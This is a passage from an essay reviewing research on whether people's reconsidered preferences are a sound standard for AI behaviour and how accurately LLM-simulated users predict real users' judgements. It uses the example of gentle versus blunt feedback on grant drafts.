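The way the bets appeared on screen also affected people's choices. About half of the participants chose a bet with worse odds, like Bet B, at least once, but none of another 112 people, who saw only a plain list of prizes and probabilities, did. The plain list made it easy to see which bet had the better odds, and it hid the possibility of missing out. Most of the clear violations of the other three rules were intentional with either display.

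### When both sides get an argument

Herweg and colleagues contrast this approach with that of Humphrey and Kruse (2024), who gave people an argument against their own choices. Their study concerned the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same when a particular event happens, that event shouldn't affect which bet you choose. Slovic and Tversky ran a similar test in 1974, but with only 29 people and imaginary money.

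Humphrey and Kruse's 147 participants chose between real bets. The 60 who broke the rule then read an argument for following it, and 32 switched to following it. The 87 who followed the rule read an argument for a well-known way of breaking it, and 31 switched to breaking it that way. The share of people who broke the rule was about 41% both before and after the arguments.

The overall figure hardly moved, but 65 of the 147 people had changed sides on whether to follow the rule, so the steady total isn't evidence of firm views. The argument for the rule persuaded a larger share of its readers than the argument against it did, which suggests that people weren't simply doing as they were told. Still, if Humphrey and Kruse had given an argument only to the rule-breakers, violations would have fallen by about half, so a reconsidered answer depends on what the person was asked to consider.

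An assistant could easily bias the result in the same way. If it challenges only the applicants who ask for gentle comments, some will switch to blunt ones, and blunt comments will look like the more reflective choice. To avoid this, it would also have to challenge the applicants who ask for blunt comments, perhaps by pointing out that harsh comments the night before a deadline can make a draft worse.

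### Prices and choices again

The conflicts so far have been between two choices, or between a choice and a rule. In the classic preference reversal, a choice conflicts with a price, and reconsideration seems to have less effect.

Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund (2010) asked people to put prices on simple gambles and to choose between each gamble and its expected value in cash. For example, a 10% chance of winning $20 is worth $2 on average. Someone who would pay $3 for it but prefers $2 in cash has given conflicting answers. People's prices and choices implied different attitudes to risk, and the gap remained when they could see both answers and change either one.

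This deserves considerable weight because it tests the kind of conflict that started the debate over constructed preferences. It also fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding that some students kept reversing their preferences after being reminded of their earlier answers. People may not notice the conflict, since they have to work out what a price implies about a choice, or they may notice it but regard buying and choosing as different things. Either way, developers who ask for ratings or prices can't count on these matching people's choices once people have reviewed their answers.

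Reflection may do more to reduce framing effects. Benjamin and colleagues review four experiments in which people wrote down their reasons before choosing between programmes or gambles. The framing effect disappeared in one experiment and shrank in the other three. However, writing down reasons makes people worse at some other kinds of problem.

### How well first answers predict reconsidered ones

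The Cornell figures allow a rough estimate. Over the two sessions, the average returning student faced 16.7 conflicting pairs and 2.5 cycles, and resolved 46% of the pairs and 73% of the cycles. If each resolution changed one answer, the number of changed answers was

0.46 × 16.7 + 0.73 × 2.5 ≈ 9.5

Students gave 74 first answers over the two sessions, so about 87% stayed the same. The real figure could be somewhat lower, because ranking the options in a cycle can change several answers at once. Most of the unchanged answers were also never seriously challenged.

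An answer that conflicts with another is much less likely to hold up on reflection. If someone resolves the conflict by settling on one option, they keep only one of their two original answers. A developer who had collected just one of the two, without knowing which the person would keep, would have been right half the time.

Benjamin and colleagues looked for a way of asking that reliably produced the answer people end up with, but found none among their seven presentations. They had expected students to move towards the choices they had made in the simpler presentations, but the students didn't.

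First answers may be a better guide to groups than to individuals. In a statistical model that treats every violation as an error, the variance of the students' errors fell by about 70% over the two sessions, while their average attitude to risk showed no clear change. Students shifted slightly towards riskier options. Under the model, this happened because they made fewer errors and most of them already preferred those options. If so, the first answers correctly showed which options the majority preferred but understated the size of that majority. This result depends on the model and on a group of students who were unusually willing to take risks.

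How well first answers predict reconsidered ones also depends on the kind of question. First answers are least reliable when people choose in a circle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) or don't realise that two descriptions are equivalent, because they fix these conflicts most readily. When people stand by both of their conflicting answers, as they often do with prices and choices, their first answers predict their reconsidered ones very well. The developer can then predict both answers accurately, but still has to decide which to use.

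Nearly all of this evidence comes from gambles, and much of it from students. Researchers can prove that two descriptions of a gamble are equivalent, but they have no such proof that an applicant who wants gentle comments from an assistant and finds a colleague's kind ones useless is being inconsistent. The applicant might reply that the colleague was only being polite and that an assistant can be both gentle and useful. Applicants could make this kind of argument more easily than the Cornell students, who, in 56.8% of the cases where they kept their conflicting choices, said that the situations were different enough.

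In *PRISM-X*, most people still agreed with the wishes for AI behaviour they had stated two years earlier, but nobody had shown them an inconsistency. A closer test would be to ask applicants what kind of comments they want, give them a gentle set and a blunt set, and record which set they work from. The researcher could then show them what they asked for and which set they used, and ask whether they want to change either.

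## Is the answer given on reflection the right standard?

If an applicant says "gentle" at first and "blunt" after an hour's thought, the second answer isn't better just because it came later. Anyone who wants a simulated user to match the second answer needs a reason to defer to it. The usual reason is that people who have thought longer know more and make fewer mistakes.

### The better-informed self

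In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for bringing all the relevant available information to mind, vividly and repeatedly. Suppose an applicant dreads blunt comments because a teacher once humiliated them. If the dread would fade once they had clearly pictured what an assistant's blunt comments are like, Brandt would not count it as rational.

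In his 1986 article "Moral Realism", Peter Railton turned the informed self into an adviser. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton's test is what the informed self would want for the uninformed one. This matters in the case of the grant because an applicant who already knew everything wrong with the draft would have no use for comments, but could still want their less informed self to get blunt ones.

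On both accounts, people can be wrong about what they want, but nobody else gets to decide for them. Economists rely on people's own preferences for a similar reason. Thoma (2020) notes that doing so shows humility about what is in other people's interests. But economists still have to decide what to do when those preferences conflict. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They go by what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

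Sometimes it is easy to tell a preference from a mistake. If two companies sell identical electricity and a household picks the more expensive tariff because the price list is confusing, it has made a mistake. It is harder to tell in an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe. Students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. Being told they own the mug seems a poor reason for students to more than double its value, but that doesn't show which price is wrong.

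### Can anyone be fully informed?

David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that people can picture the same facts vividly in many ways, and may want different things as a result. An applicant could picture the funder's rejection rate as a number or as a corridor full of disappointed colleagues, and neither is the one ideally vivid version.

In 1994, David Sobel questioned whether one person could know what different lives are like, since some lives depend on ignorance. Nobody can know firsthand what it is like to live in a closed religious community, unaware of any alternative, while also remembering the alternatives. Wiping the person's memory between lives and restoring everything at the end would avoid this conflict, but it is hard to see why someone who had just been through that would be a good judge. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that absorbing so much information could change a person's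 character. The informed version of the person might then care about things the original doesn't, and the original would have little reason to take their advice.

These are serious objections to full information as a definition of what is good for someone. They are much weaker against the modest standard of adequate information, because telling applicants, for example, that the panel funds one proposal in ten won't turn them into different people.

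But the modest standard requires somebody to decide which facts are adequate, and David Enoch asked in 2005 what could justify such a decision. We trust people who read a clock in good light because good light helps them get the time right. If there is no independent fact about what the applicant should want, we have no similar reason to prefer one set of conditions for reflecting over another.

### Joe and the cake

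Infante and colleagues make the more basic objection that even perfect reasoning may not settle what a person prefers. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but no limits on attention, information, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But logic alone doesn't determine how to weigh health against enjoyment, so he may conclude that neither option is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes it.

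Removing all of Joe's mistakes might therefore leave him without a settled preference between cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification assumes he would still have one. It treats a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts them. Economists who use the approach don't explain how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

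Hausman replied that we can often work out what matters to people without supposing any such agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered by describing Joe in two settings. In front of the mirror, he regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria, hungry and without enough money for cake, he would regret having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which setting brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on the setting.

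This reply shows that regret in one setting can't settle whether a choice was a lapse, but Hausman's approach still works when the regret is nearly universal. If Joe regretted the cake in almost every setting, including in the cafeteria ten minutes later, it would be reasonable to call it a lapse, and a researcher could collect that evidence. An applicant who asks for gentle comments because they wrongly believe the budget adds up has also made a mistake, which someone can correct. But they may not be mistaken if they know it doesn't add up and have weighed a night's sleep against a slightly better chance of funding.

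### The same arguments in a different order

Even without mistakes, reflecting on the same information can lead to opposite preferences, because the order in which someone learns things can affect how they interpret them. Suppose an applicant reads two true stories, one about a lab that lost its funding because kind reviewers never mentioned a fatal flaw, and one about a talented researcher who gave up after a savage review. If the applicant reads about the lab first, they may decide that comfort is a luxury and then see the researcher as too fragile. If they read about the researcher first, they may decide that harsh criticism does lasting harm and then blame the lab's failure on careless reviewers.

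Letting applicants reflect in whatever way they trust most may not help, because they may also be torn about which way that is, or their answer may depend on what they have just read. Asking them afterwards whether they approve of the process is a weak check, since a process that changes people's views can also lead them to approve of it.

We need evidence to know how often people would reach different answers by different routes of reflection. Changing the order of two survey questions once roughly doubled American support for admitting communist reporters, so the order in which people consider things may well matter. But those were quick answers, and longer thought might reduce the effect. Different routes may also lead to many of the same answers. For example, hardly any would lead an applicant to want comments that are both cruel and wrong.

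### When thinking about reasons backfires

Reflection might not lead to a single answer, and Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found in 1991 that it can also lead to a worse one. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings of students who analysed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

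Wilson and Schooler then gave students descriptions of psychology courses they could take the following term. Some analysed their reasons for wanting to take each course, and others rated how much every piece of information affected them. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Students are arguably entitled to disagree with experts about jam. A 1993 experiment by Wilson, Schooler and four colleagues avoids this problem by using students' own later opinions as the standard. The researchers invited 43 women to choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of an Impressionist-style painting or a humorous picture. Of those who first analysed their reasons, 36% took a humorous poster, compared with 5% of the rest. When the researchers phoned about three weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their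 posters than the others were.

Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a picture is funny than why a Monet is pleasant to live with. People then adopt the preference their stated reasons support, but their original feeling returns later. This fits the choice-blindness experiments, where people fluently explained choices they hadn't made.

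These samples are small, so the size of the effects is uncertain. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic again found that giving reasons worsened performance on a task that called for intuition, but it improved performance on an analytical task. The bolder claim that people make better complex choices when distracted from thinking about them is poorly supported. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage in a 2015 replication with 399 participants. The evidence therefore supports caution about one kind of reflection, but not a preference for snap judgements in general. Showing people a conflict between their answers is also different from asking them to justify a taste.

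The warning does apply to feedback. Applicants can easily justify wanting blunt comments by saying that such comments are honest and save time. It is harder to admit to being unable to write for two days after reading them, and an applicant may not have noticed the pattern. An assistant that asks applicants to explain their preference could therefore push them towards blunt comments, whether or not those serve them well.

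### Standards that researchers can measure

#### Endorsement and satisfaction later on

Asking the real person again in three months, once the consequences are visible, avoids having to imagine what a better-informed version of them would say. But luck affects the answer. An applicant whose proposal failed because the funder ran out of money may still blame the gentle comments. The timing matters too, since someone who felt crushed in the first week may be grateful by the twelfth week.

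The poster experiment measured people's satisfaction after living with the result, which doesn't require them to judge their earlier decision. But satisfaction also depends on context. Infante and colleagues point to research showing that people's ratings of their own lives vary with what they are paying attention to. Commitment can raise satisfaction too. In a 2002 study by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, photography students who couldn't exchange the print they had kept liked it more than students who could. An applicant may likewise grow fond of whichever comments they got.

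A developer could deal with part of this by giving gentle comments to a random half of applicants and blunt ones to the rest, then comparing the two groups later. That would show which style leaves people more satisfied on average, but not which one a particular applicant would have preferred, because no applicant gets both styles for the same deadline.

#### Setting aside misunderstandings

A more cautious approach is to discard answers that rest on a mistake, without making any claim about what the person would otherwise want. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a version of this in the 2000s. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of finding mistaken answers. The researchers call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently.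 People can misunderstand their options, or understand them and still fail to pick the best one by their own standards. The researchers don't try to show that anyone has the wrong standards, because they doubt that evidence could prove it.

In the main experiment, 999 people made choices such as $14 for certain or a 50% chance of $30. People usually take the certain amount even when the gamble is worth slightly more on average, and economists disagree about whether this caution is a preference or a mistake. Each gamble also had a risk-free version, in which the second option paid 50% of $30. This version has a right answer, since $15 is more than $14.

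The three tests gave three different verdicts on people's caution:

| Test | Result | Verdict on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person state the possible payments and their chances? | People who could took the safer option 75% of the time; those who couldn't, 67% | Not a result of misunderstanding |
| Is the person confident? | Confident people took the safer option 78% of the time; unconfident people, 43% | The lack of caution is the mistake |
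| Do people show the same pattern in the risk-free twin? | They favoured the "safer" option in 76% of gambles and 64% of twins | Caution is the mistake |

Bernheim and colleagues then examined why the tests disagreed. When they asked people why they weren't fully confident about a gamble, the main reason suggested a possible mistake in only 22% of cases. In half, people were unsure simply because the option they had picked was risky. People responded similarly to gambles and twins largely because they mistook the twins for gambles. In a later experiment with a prominent reminder that the twins involved no risk, people took the "safer" option in 53% of twins, close to the 50% that correct answers would produce, but still took it in 76% of gambles.

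The remaining test, whether people understood the options, is sound but narrow. In the risk-free tasks, people who had described the options correctly made the right choice 97% of the time, compared with 65% for those who hadn't. But about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described the options perfectly, so passing the test doesn't show that an answer is free of mistakes.

A developer could use the same idea by asking applicants what they expect each kind of comment to contain. If an applicant chooses gentle comments while wrongly believing that they list every problem the blunt ones do, the developer should set that answer aside. The developer shouldn't record "blunt" instead, since the applicant might want gentle comments anyway.

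### What a simulator would have to reproduce

The choice of standard changes what a simulated user has to get right, and what data from real people could show that it had.

| Standard | What the simulator must reproduce | Data needed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | The wishes of someone who knows everything relevant | None exist, because nobody is in that position |
| Reconsidered answer | Which answers people change after a particular challenge, and how | Answers before and after that challenge |
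| Later endorsement | How people judge their choice after a set time | Repeated interviews |
| Later satisfaction | How each option works out and how people then feel | Reports from people randomly given each option |
| No misunderstanding | The answers of people who understand the options | Answers paired with comprehension questions |

A model could speak exactly like an applicant and still fail to predict that person's satisfaction three weeks later, since applicants often can't predict it themselves. An accurate imitation may even fail the misunderstanding standard. If many applicants wrongly think that gentle comments are complete, a simulator that reproduces this mistake will match their first answers but fail that standard. Giving the model the correct facts is easy, but it must also weigh them as the applicant would, and only the applicant's own answers can show whether it does.

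If some people have no single reflective answer, a simulator that always gives one will misrepresent them. One way to handle this is to follow Bernheim and Rangel, who accept a preference when it stays the same across all the conditions that shouldn't matter and leave the remaining cases undecided.

Suppose 55 of 100 applicants end up wanting blunt comments whichever of the two stories they read first, 20 end up wanting gentle ones, and the other 25 end up wanting whichever kind the first story favors. Then between 55% and 80% of applicants prefer blunt comments, depending on the order, so a company choosing one default for everyone can still tell what the majority wants. But if a researcher picks the order by a coin flip for each person, a simulator that isn't given the order can match at most 87.5 of the 100 individual answers on average, which is the 75 that don't depend on the order plus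 half of the other 25. A simulator that is given the order could match all 100, but for 25 of them it would only be predicting the effect of the order.

For those 25 people, the assistant's instructions should not list "be gentle" or "be blunt" as a settled preference. The assistant could show them one comment in both styles and let them pick, though they might pick differently next time.

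## How well do simulated users predict the judgements of the people they are modelled on?

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues tested whether simulated users answer as real people would. They had GPT-4o play each of the people who had judged their four models and asked it the same questions.

The participants already had a history with the project. In 2023, 1,500 people described their background, their values and how they wanted AI to behave, and rated replies from various models. In 2025, 530 of them came back to compare these four:

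- **Generic:** a small Llama model from Meta
- **Pooled training:** the same model with further training on everyone's 2023 ratings
- **Personal training:** the same model trained to adapt to each person's own ratings, using a method called P-DPO
- **Personal prompt:** a Llama model with a description of the person in its instructions

Each person had four rounds of conversation, about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. In each round they talked to all four models and then ranked them. On average, people liked the personally trained model best and the one with the personal prompt least.

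GPT-4o received each person's 2023 profile and ranked the same models under two conditions:

- **Real transcripts:** GPT-4o read the person's four conversations from a round, then ranked the models.
- **Own conversations:** GPT-4o got the same instructions about the topic, talked to each model for as many turns as the person had, then ranked them.

Self-play resembles the own-conversations condition, because there is no human conversation for the model to read.

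The overall scores closely matched those from people's rankings (correlations of 0.99 and 0.98). When it held its own conversations, GPT-4o also put all four models in the right order, which a random ranking would do one time in 24.

### How close were the individual rankings?

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by checking every pair of items. Four models make six pairs, so

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

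Suppose a person ranks the models A, B, C, D and the simulation ranks them A, C, D, B. The rankings agree on four of the six pairs (A above B, A above C, A above D and C above D) and disagree on two (B and C, B and D). Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1 and random rankings average 0.

Across 1,855 rounds, the simulation and the person agreed on about 61% of pairs with real transcripts (average tau 0.22) and about 56% with own conversations (average tau 0.11). Chance agreement would be 50%.

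People aren't perfectly consistent either, so a fairer test is how far the simulation got from chance towards people's own consistency:

share of possible improvement = (simulation − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

For naming a person's favourite model from real transcripts, this is (40.1 − 25)/(68.8 − 25), or 34%.

| | Chance | Own conversations | Real transcripts | Self-consistency ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
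| Average tau | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Share of possible improvement in tau | | 19% | 39% | |
| Favourite model identified | 25% | 32.3% | 40.1% | 68.8% |
| Share of possible improvement in favourites | | 17% | 34% | |

Even these modest shares are flattering, because chance is a low bar. Someone who knew nothing about a person could simply name the model that most people like. Compared with the generic model, the odds that a person would rank a model first were 1.7 times as high for personal training, 1.6 times for pooled training and 0.8 times for the personal prompt. The personally trained model's share of first places was therefore about

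1.7 / (1.7 + 1.6 + 1 + 0.8) = 33%

Always naming the most popular model would be right about a third of the time, slightly better than the 32.3% GPT-4o achieved after holding its own conversations. When given real transcripts, GPT-4o beat this rule but closed only about 19% of the gap between 33% and the ceiling. The rule needs some human data, because a developer has to ask people which model they prefer.

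### What the ceiling measures

Kirk and colleagues calculated the ceiling by comparing each person's ratings with their ranking in the same round, so only the method of asking differed. Across all the study's methods, an average of 65% agreed on the top model in a given round.

The ceiling does not measure whether people would stand by their answers on reflection. Someone who enjoys flattery could be perfectly consistent, giving the most flattering model both the highest rating and the top rank, and still regret both answers a week later.

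As with noisy answers about gentle and blunt comments, the ceiling isn't a strict limit if people have settled preferences. Suppose each answer names a person's settled favourite with probability a. If errors are independent and fall evenly on the other three models, two answers agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²/3

If this equals 68.8%, then *a* is about 82%. A simulation that knew everyone's settled favourite would match that share of their answers, so on this view the simulations fell even further short than the table suggests.

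The ceiling may be too high for the own-conversations condition, though, because people judged the same four conversations twice, while GPT-4o judged conversations that those people had never had. A fairer ceiling would use people who talked to all four models again before ranking them a second time.

Simulated users can also be compared with human stand-ins. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, had people and language models judge replies from a particular user's point of view. On standard prompts, the models agreed with the human judges 89.5% of the time. On prompts rewritten to suit the user, they agreed 50.0% of the time, while the human judges agreed with each other 40.0% of the time. The sample was very small, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that a human stand-in may not easily succeed where a simulated user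 fails.

### Where GPT-4o went wrong

GPT-4o's bias towards the first model on the list was weaker with real transcripts than with its own conversations, but still clear. It ranked the first model listed as the best 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. People leaned slightly the other way, choosing the last model listed as the best 28.6% of the time. To reduce the effect on individual predictions, a developer would have to ask GPT-4o about the same person several times, with the models in different orders, and combine the answers.

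The simulated users also brought up a narrower range of topics. They favoured long-running debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Real people also raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, British immigration and recent news. The difference was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real people's conversations varied most and the simulated ones were much alike.

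A poor choice of opening topic doesn't seem to be the main problem, however. When Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the person's real opening message and let it continue from there, it still identified the favourite only about 32% of the time, and its overall scores reversed the order of the bottom two models. Reading the whole conversation helped more, perhaps because it shows what the person went on to ask and how each model replied.

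The rest of the conversation differed a great deal. A newer language model, grading on a ten-point scale, gave real users an average of 7.3 for naturalness and simulated users 2.3. Simulated users also praised and agreed with the assistant more, averaging 3.4 for sycophancy against 1.2 for real users. The four models responded to simulated users with more specific and more opinionated replies. Flattery from either side led to slightly more from the other in real conversations, whereas in simulated ones the assistant became less flattering after the user became more so. GPT-4o was therefore judging assistants that behaved differently from the ones people had talked to.

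The simulated users' predictions were better when the profile was relevant to the topic. Tau was about 0.06 when people could talk about anything, 0.14 for emotional wellbeing and 0.17 for personal values.

### An old profile and a prompt that backfired

The profile that GPT-4o worked from was two years old. 92% of people agreed that their 2023 description of ideal AI behaviour still represented their preferences, but 46.8% changed it when the researchers invited them to edit it until it did. So at least 39% of participants endorsed the old description and then changed it.

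Many of these changes were small, and some only corrected spelling. Others removed a rule or added an exception, so that "never give an opinion" might become "don't give an opinion unless I ask". Across the whole group, only the wish for guidance tailored to the individual clearly became more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

Overall, people rated the models with a personal prompt 3.6 points out of 100 lower than the generic model, which had no information about them. For some participants, the prompt contained only their demographics. For others, it contained a summary that GPT-4o had written from their stated wishes, past conversations and ratings, which is similar to a distilled prompt. The result is therefore also relevant to anyone who writes preferences into an assistant's instructions.

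The prompted models ranked and rated lower than the generic model largely because they gave shorter answers. Their first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model, and people tended to choose longer ones. After an adjustment for length, the disadvantage in the rankings was no longer clear, and the gap in ratings shrank to about 2 points. The summaries also received higher average ratings than demographics alone, at 59 compared with 52.

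The models were small and their prompts fairly basic, so the result may not carry over to the best current assistants. But it shows that a prompt can have side effects unrelated to the preferences it describes. For example, applicants who dislike an assistant whose instructions include "prefers gentle comments" may not object to gentleness and may just want more comments.

### What demographics can and can't predict

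Many simulated users are based on much less information about a person than GPT-4o had in *PRISM-X*. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four language models only demographic details, such as age, education and country, and compared the models' answers with real people's answers to two surveys, one on American attitudes and one on values in 63 countries.

The baseline was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best language model did no better, while a simple statistical model was right 62.2% of the time. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best language model only 27.7%. Giving credit for near misses didn't change the conclusion, and larger models didn't reliably do better.

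The models were much better at reproducing the overall spread of answers, as long as the researchers asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer. Single answers leave out the minority view. For example, if 60% of first-time applicants prefer gentle comments, a model that always gives the most likely answer will predict "gentle" for all of them.

Even when the overall spread was right, the models exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues also found that a company using the simulations to find the group with the strongest view on a question would pick the wrong group in 50–72% of cases.

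A simulation might correctly predict that most applicants prefer gentle comments, yet show a large difference between first-time and experienced applicants that doesn't exist. That is a serious problem for a developer who wants a different default for each group. The success with overall scores in *PRISM-X* doesn't rule this out, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over everyone.

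Simulations can also get the average wrong. In an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) put the same questions to several open models. When the AI sounded unsure, people used its answer 6–15% of the time, depending on the subject, while one small model did so 66–93% of the time.

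The best model tested was still off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how much the subject mattered, such as mathematics compared with law, were off by 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject made no difference would have given an error of only 4.6 points, and repeating the experiment with people would have given an error of about 3.5. The models were older and had at most 72 billion parameters, so newer ones may do better. However, deciding whether to trust an AI is closer to what an assistant deals with every day than most survey questions are.

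### What two hours of conversation buy

Since demographics reveal so little about a person, one remedy is to ask them more. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

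The researchers have since redone the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. It predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the long-running American General Social Survey without seeing those answers. Guessing the most common answer for everyone would be right 59.3% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The last column shows how much of the gap between those two figures the model closed with each kind of information.

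| What the model knew about the person | Correct answers | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |

Demographics and a self-written paragraph barely improved the predictions, as Chen and colleagues also found. An interview or a set of survey answers closed half the gap, and the two together closed two thirds. With demographics alone, the simulations agreed more often with a generic simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the person they represented (61%). With the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

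The weak result for self-written paragraphs may help explain why GPT-4o predicted individuals' judgements so poorly in *PRISM-X*, where the profiles were also short. But those profiles included how people wanted AI to behave, which is more relevant to ranking assistants than a summary of someone's life.

Park and colleagues became known for a figure of 85% from an earlier version of this work. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency, not the share of answers the simulations got right. On the current figures, the same calculation gives 69.4/79.5, or 87%, for interview-based simulations. This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 59.3/79.5, or 75%.

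When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Turning the interview into bullet points reduced it to 68.7%, so the benefit came mostly from what people said rather than how they said it. For about one question in ten, the interview contained the answer. For roughly another four in ten, it contained information the model could reason from. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a boss.

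#### Saying and doing

Adding interview and survey answers did not improve predictions of the games, in which people decided how much real money to share, invest or contribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.27 on average with demographics alone and by 0.29 with the added answers. Guessing the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players stayed closer than real people did to the choices that earned the most money.

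Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. If so, a long interview might help a model predict that an applicant will ask for blunt comments, but not whether the applicant will use them. But the games involve money and strangers, so they are only loosely comparable to feedback on a draft.

The results may also be somewhat better than a developer would get with ordinary users. Predictions were about 4 percentage points less accurate for people who did the first session but didn't return for the second. *PRISM-X* likewise relied on the minority of its original participants who came back.

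### Would a newer model fix it?

Newer models predict individuals better, but richer data improves predictions more. On the General Social Survey, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-4o by an average of 4.1 points across the five kinds of information, while adding the interview and survey answers to the demographic version raised the score by 12.4 points. Park and colleagues also gave the interviews of 50 participants to a series of OpenAI models. Accuracy rose by 5 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which reached 70%, compared with 80% for the participants' own consistency.

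If a current model improved on GPT-4o by a similar amount in *PRISM-X*, it would identify about 45% of people's favourites from real transcripts. That is only a rough guess, since ranking assistants is a different task from answering a survey. But it suggests that a better model alone would still fall well short of 68.8%.

Some distortions were worse with Opus 5.5, the newer model, than with GPT-4o. Given only demographics, GPT-4o produced answers that were 94% as spread out as people's, compared with 70% for Opus 5.5. When the simulations used interviews, GPT-4o typically exaggerated the effects in the psychology experiments by a factor of 3.3, and Opus 5.5 by a factor of 5.2. A developer who uses simulated applicants to test two wordings of a question could therefore get more accurate individual answers from a newer model but a less accurate estimate of how much the wording matters.

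Opus 5.5 simulations also agreed with themselves far more often than people did. This makes their answers easier to reproduce, but not necessarily correct. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out more generally that a model can be perfectly consistent and still assign values that the person wouldn't. If a simulated applicant says "gentle" in all 100 runs, that is no more evidence about the real applicant than a single such answer.

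The topics the data covers probably matter more than the amount of data. Park and colleagues warn that a long interview about fashion would do little to predict someone's preferences about exercise. They paid $60 for each interview and first round of surveys, which makes sense if a simulation has to answer hundreds of different questions. An assistant that only needs to know how blunt to be might learn more by asking the applicant which comments on their last draft they used.

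## Do simulated users behave like real ones in conversation?

Systems that learn from self-play infer preferences from the simulated user's reactions without asking it for a ranking, so the accuracy of those preferences depends on how realistic the reactions are. If a simulated applicant warmly thanks the assistant for comments that a real applicant would have skimmed and closed, the system will record a preference that the real applicant would not have shown.

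### An assistant playing a user

Developers train chat models to be helpful, thorough and polite, and these habits persist when the model plays a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in *Flipping the Dialogue*. In one test, GPT-4o, as the user, had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o took on the assistant's role and tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o abandoned its original request in about 29% of cases. It also tended to continue conversations past the point where real users had ended them, scoring 1.4 out of 100 at recognising those endings.

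Simulated users also write longer messages than real ones. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), people getting help with a maths problem wrote about 16 words per message, while GPT-4o playing the same role wrote 88. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, and models asked to rate the service often scored it more favourably than people did.

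A real applicant might paste in a draft, type "thoughts?" and mention the deadline only after the first comments are useless. If the simulated applicant explains everything at the start and waits patiently, the transcript won't contain the irritation that would have shown what the applicant wanted.

### The same shop with different customers

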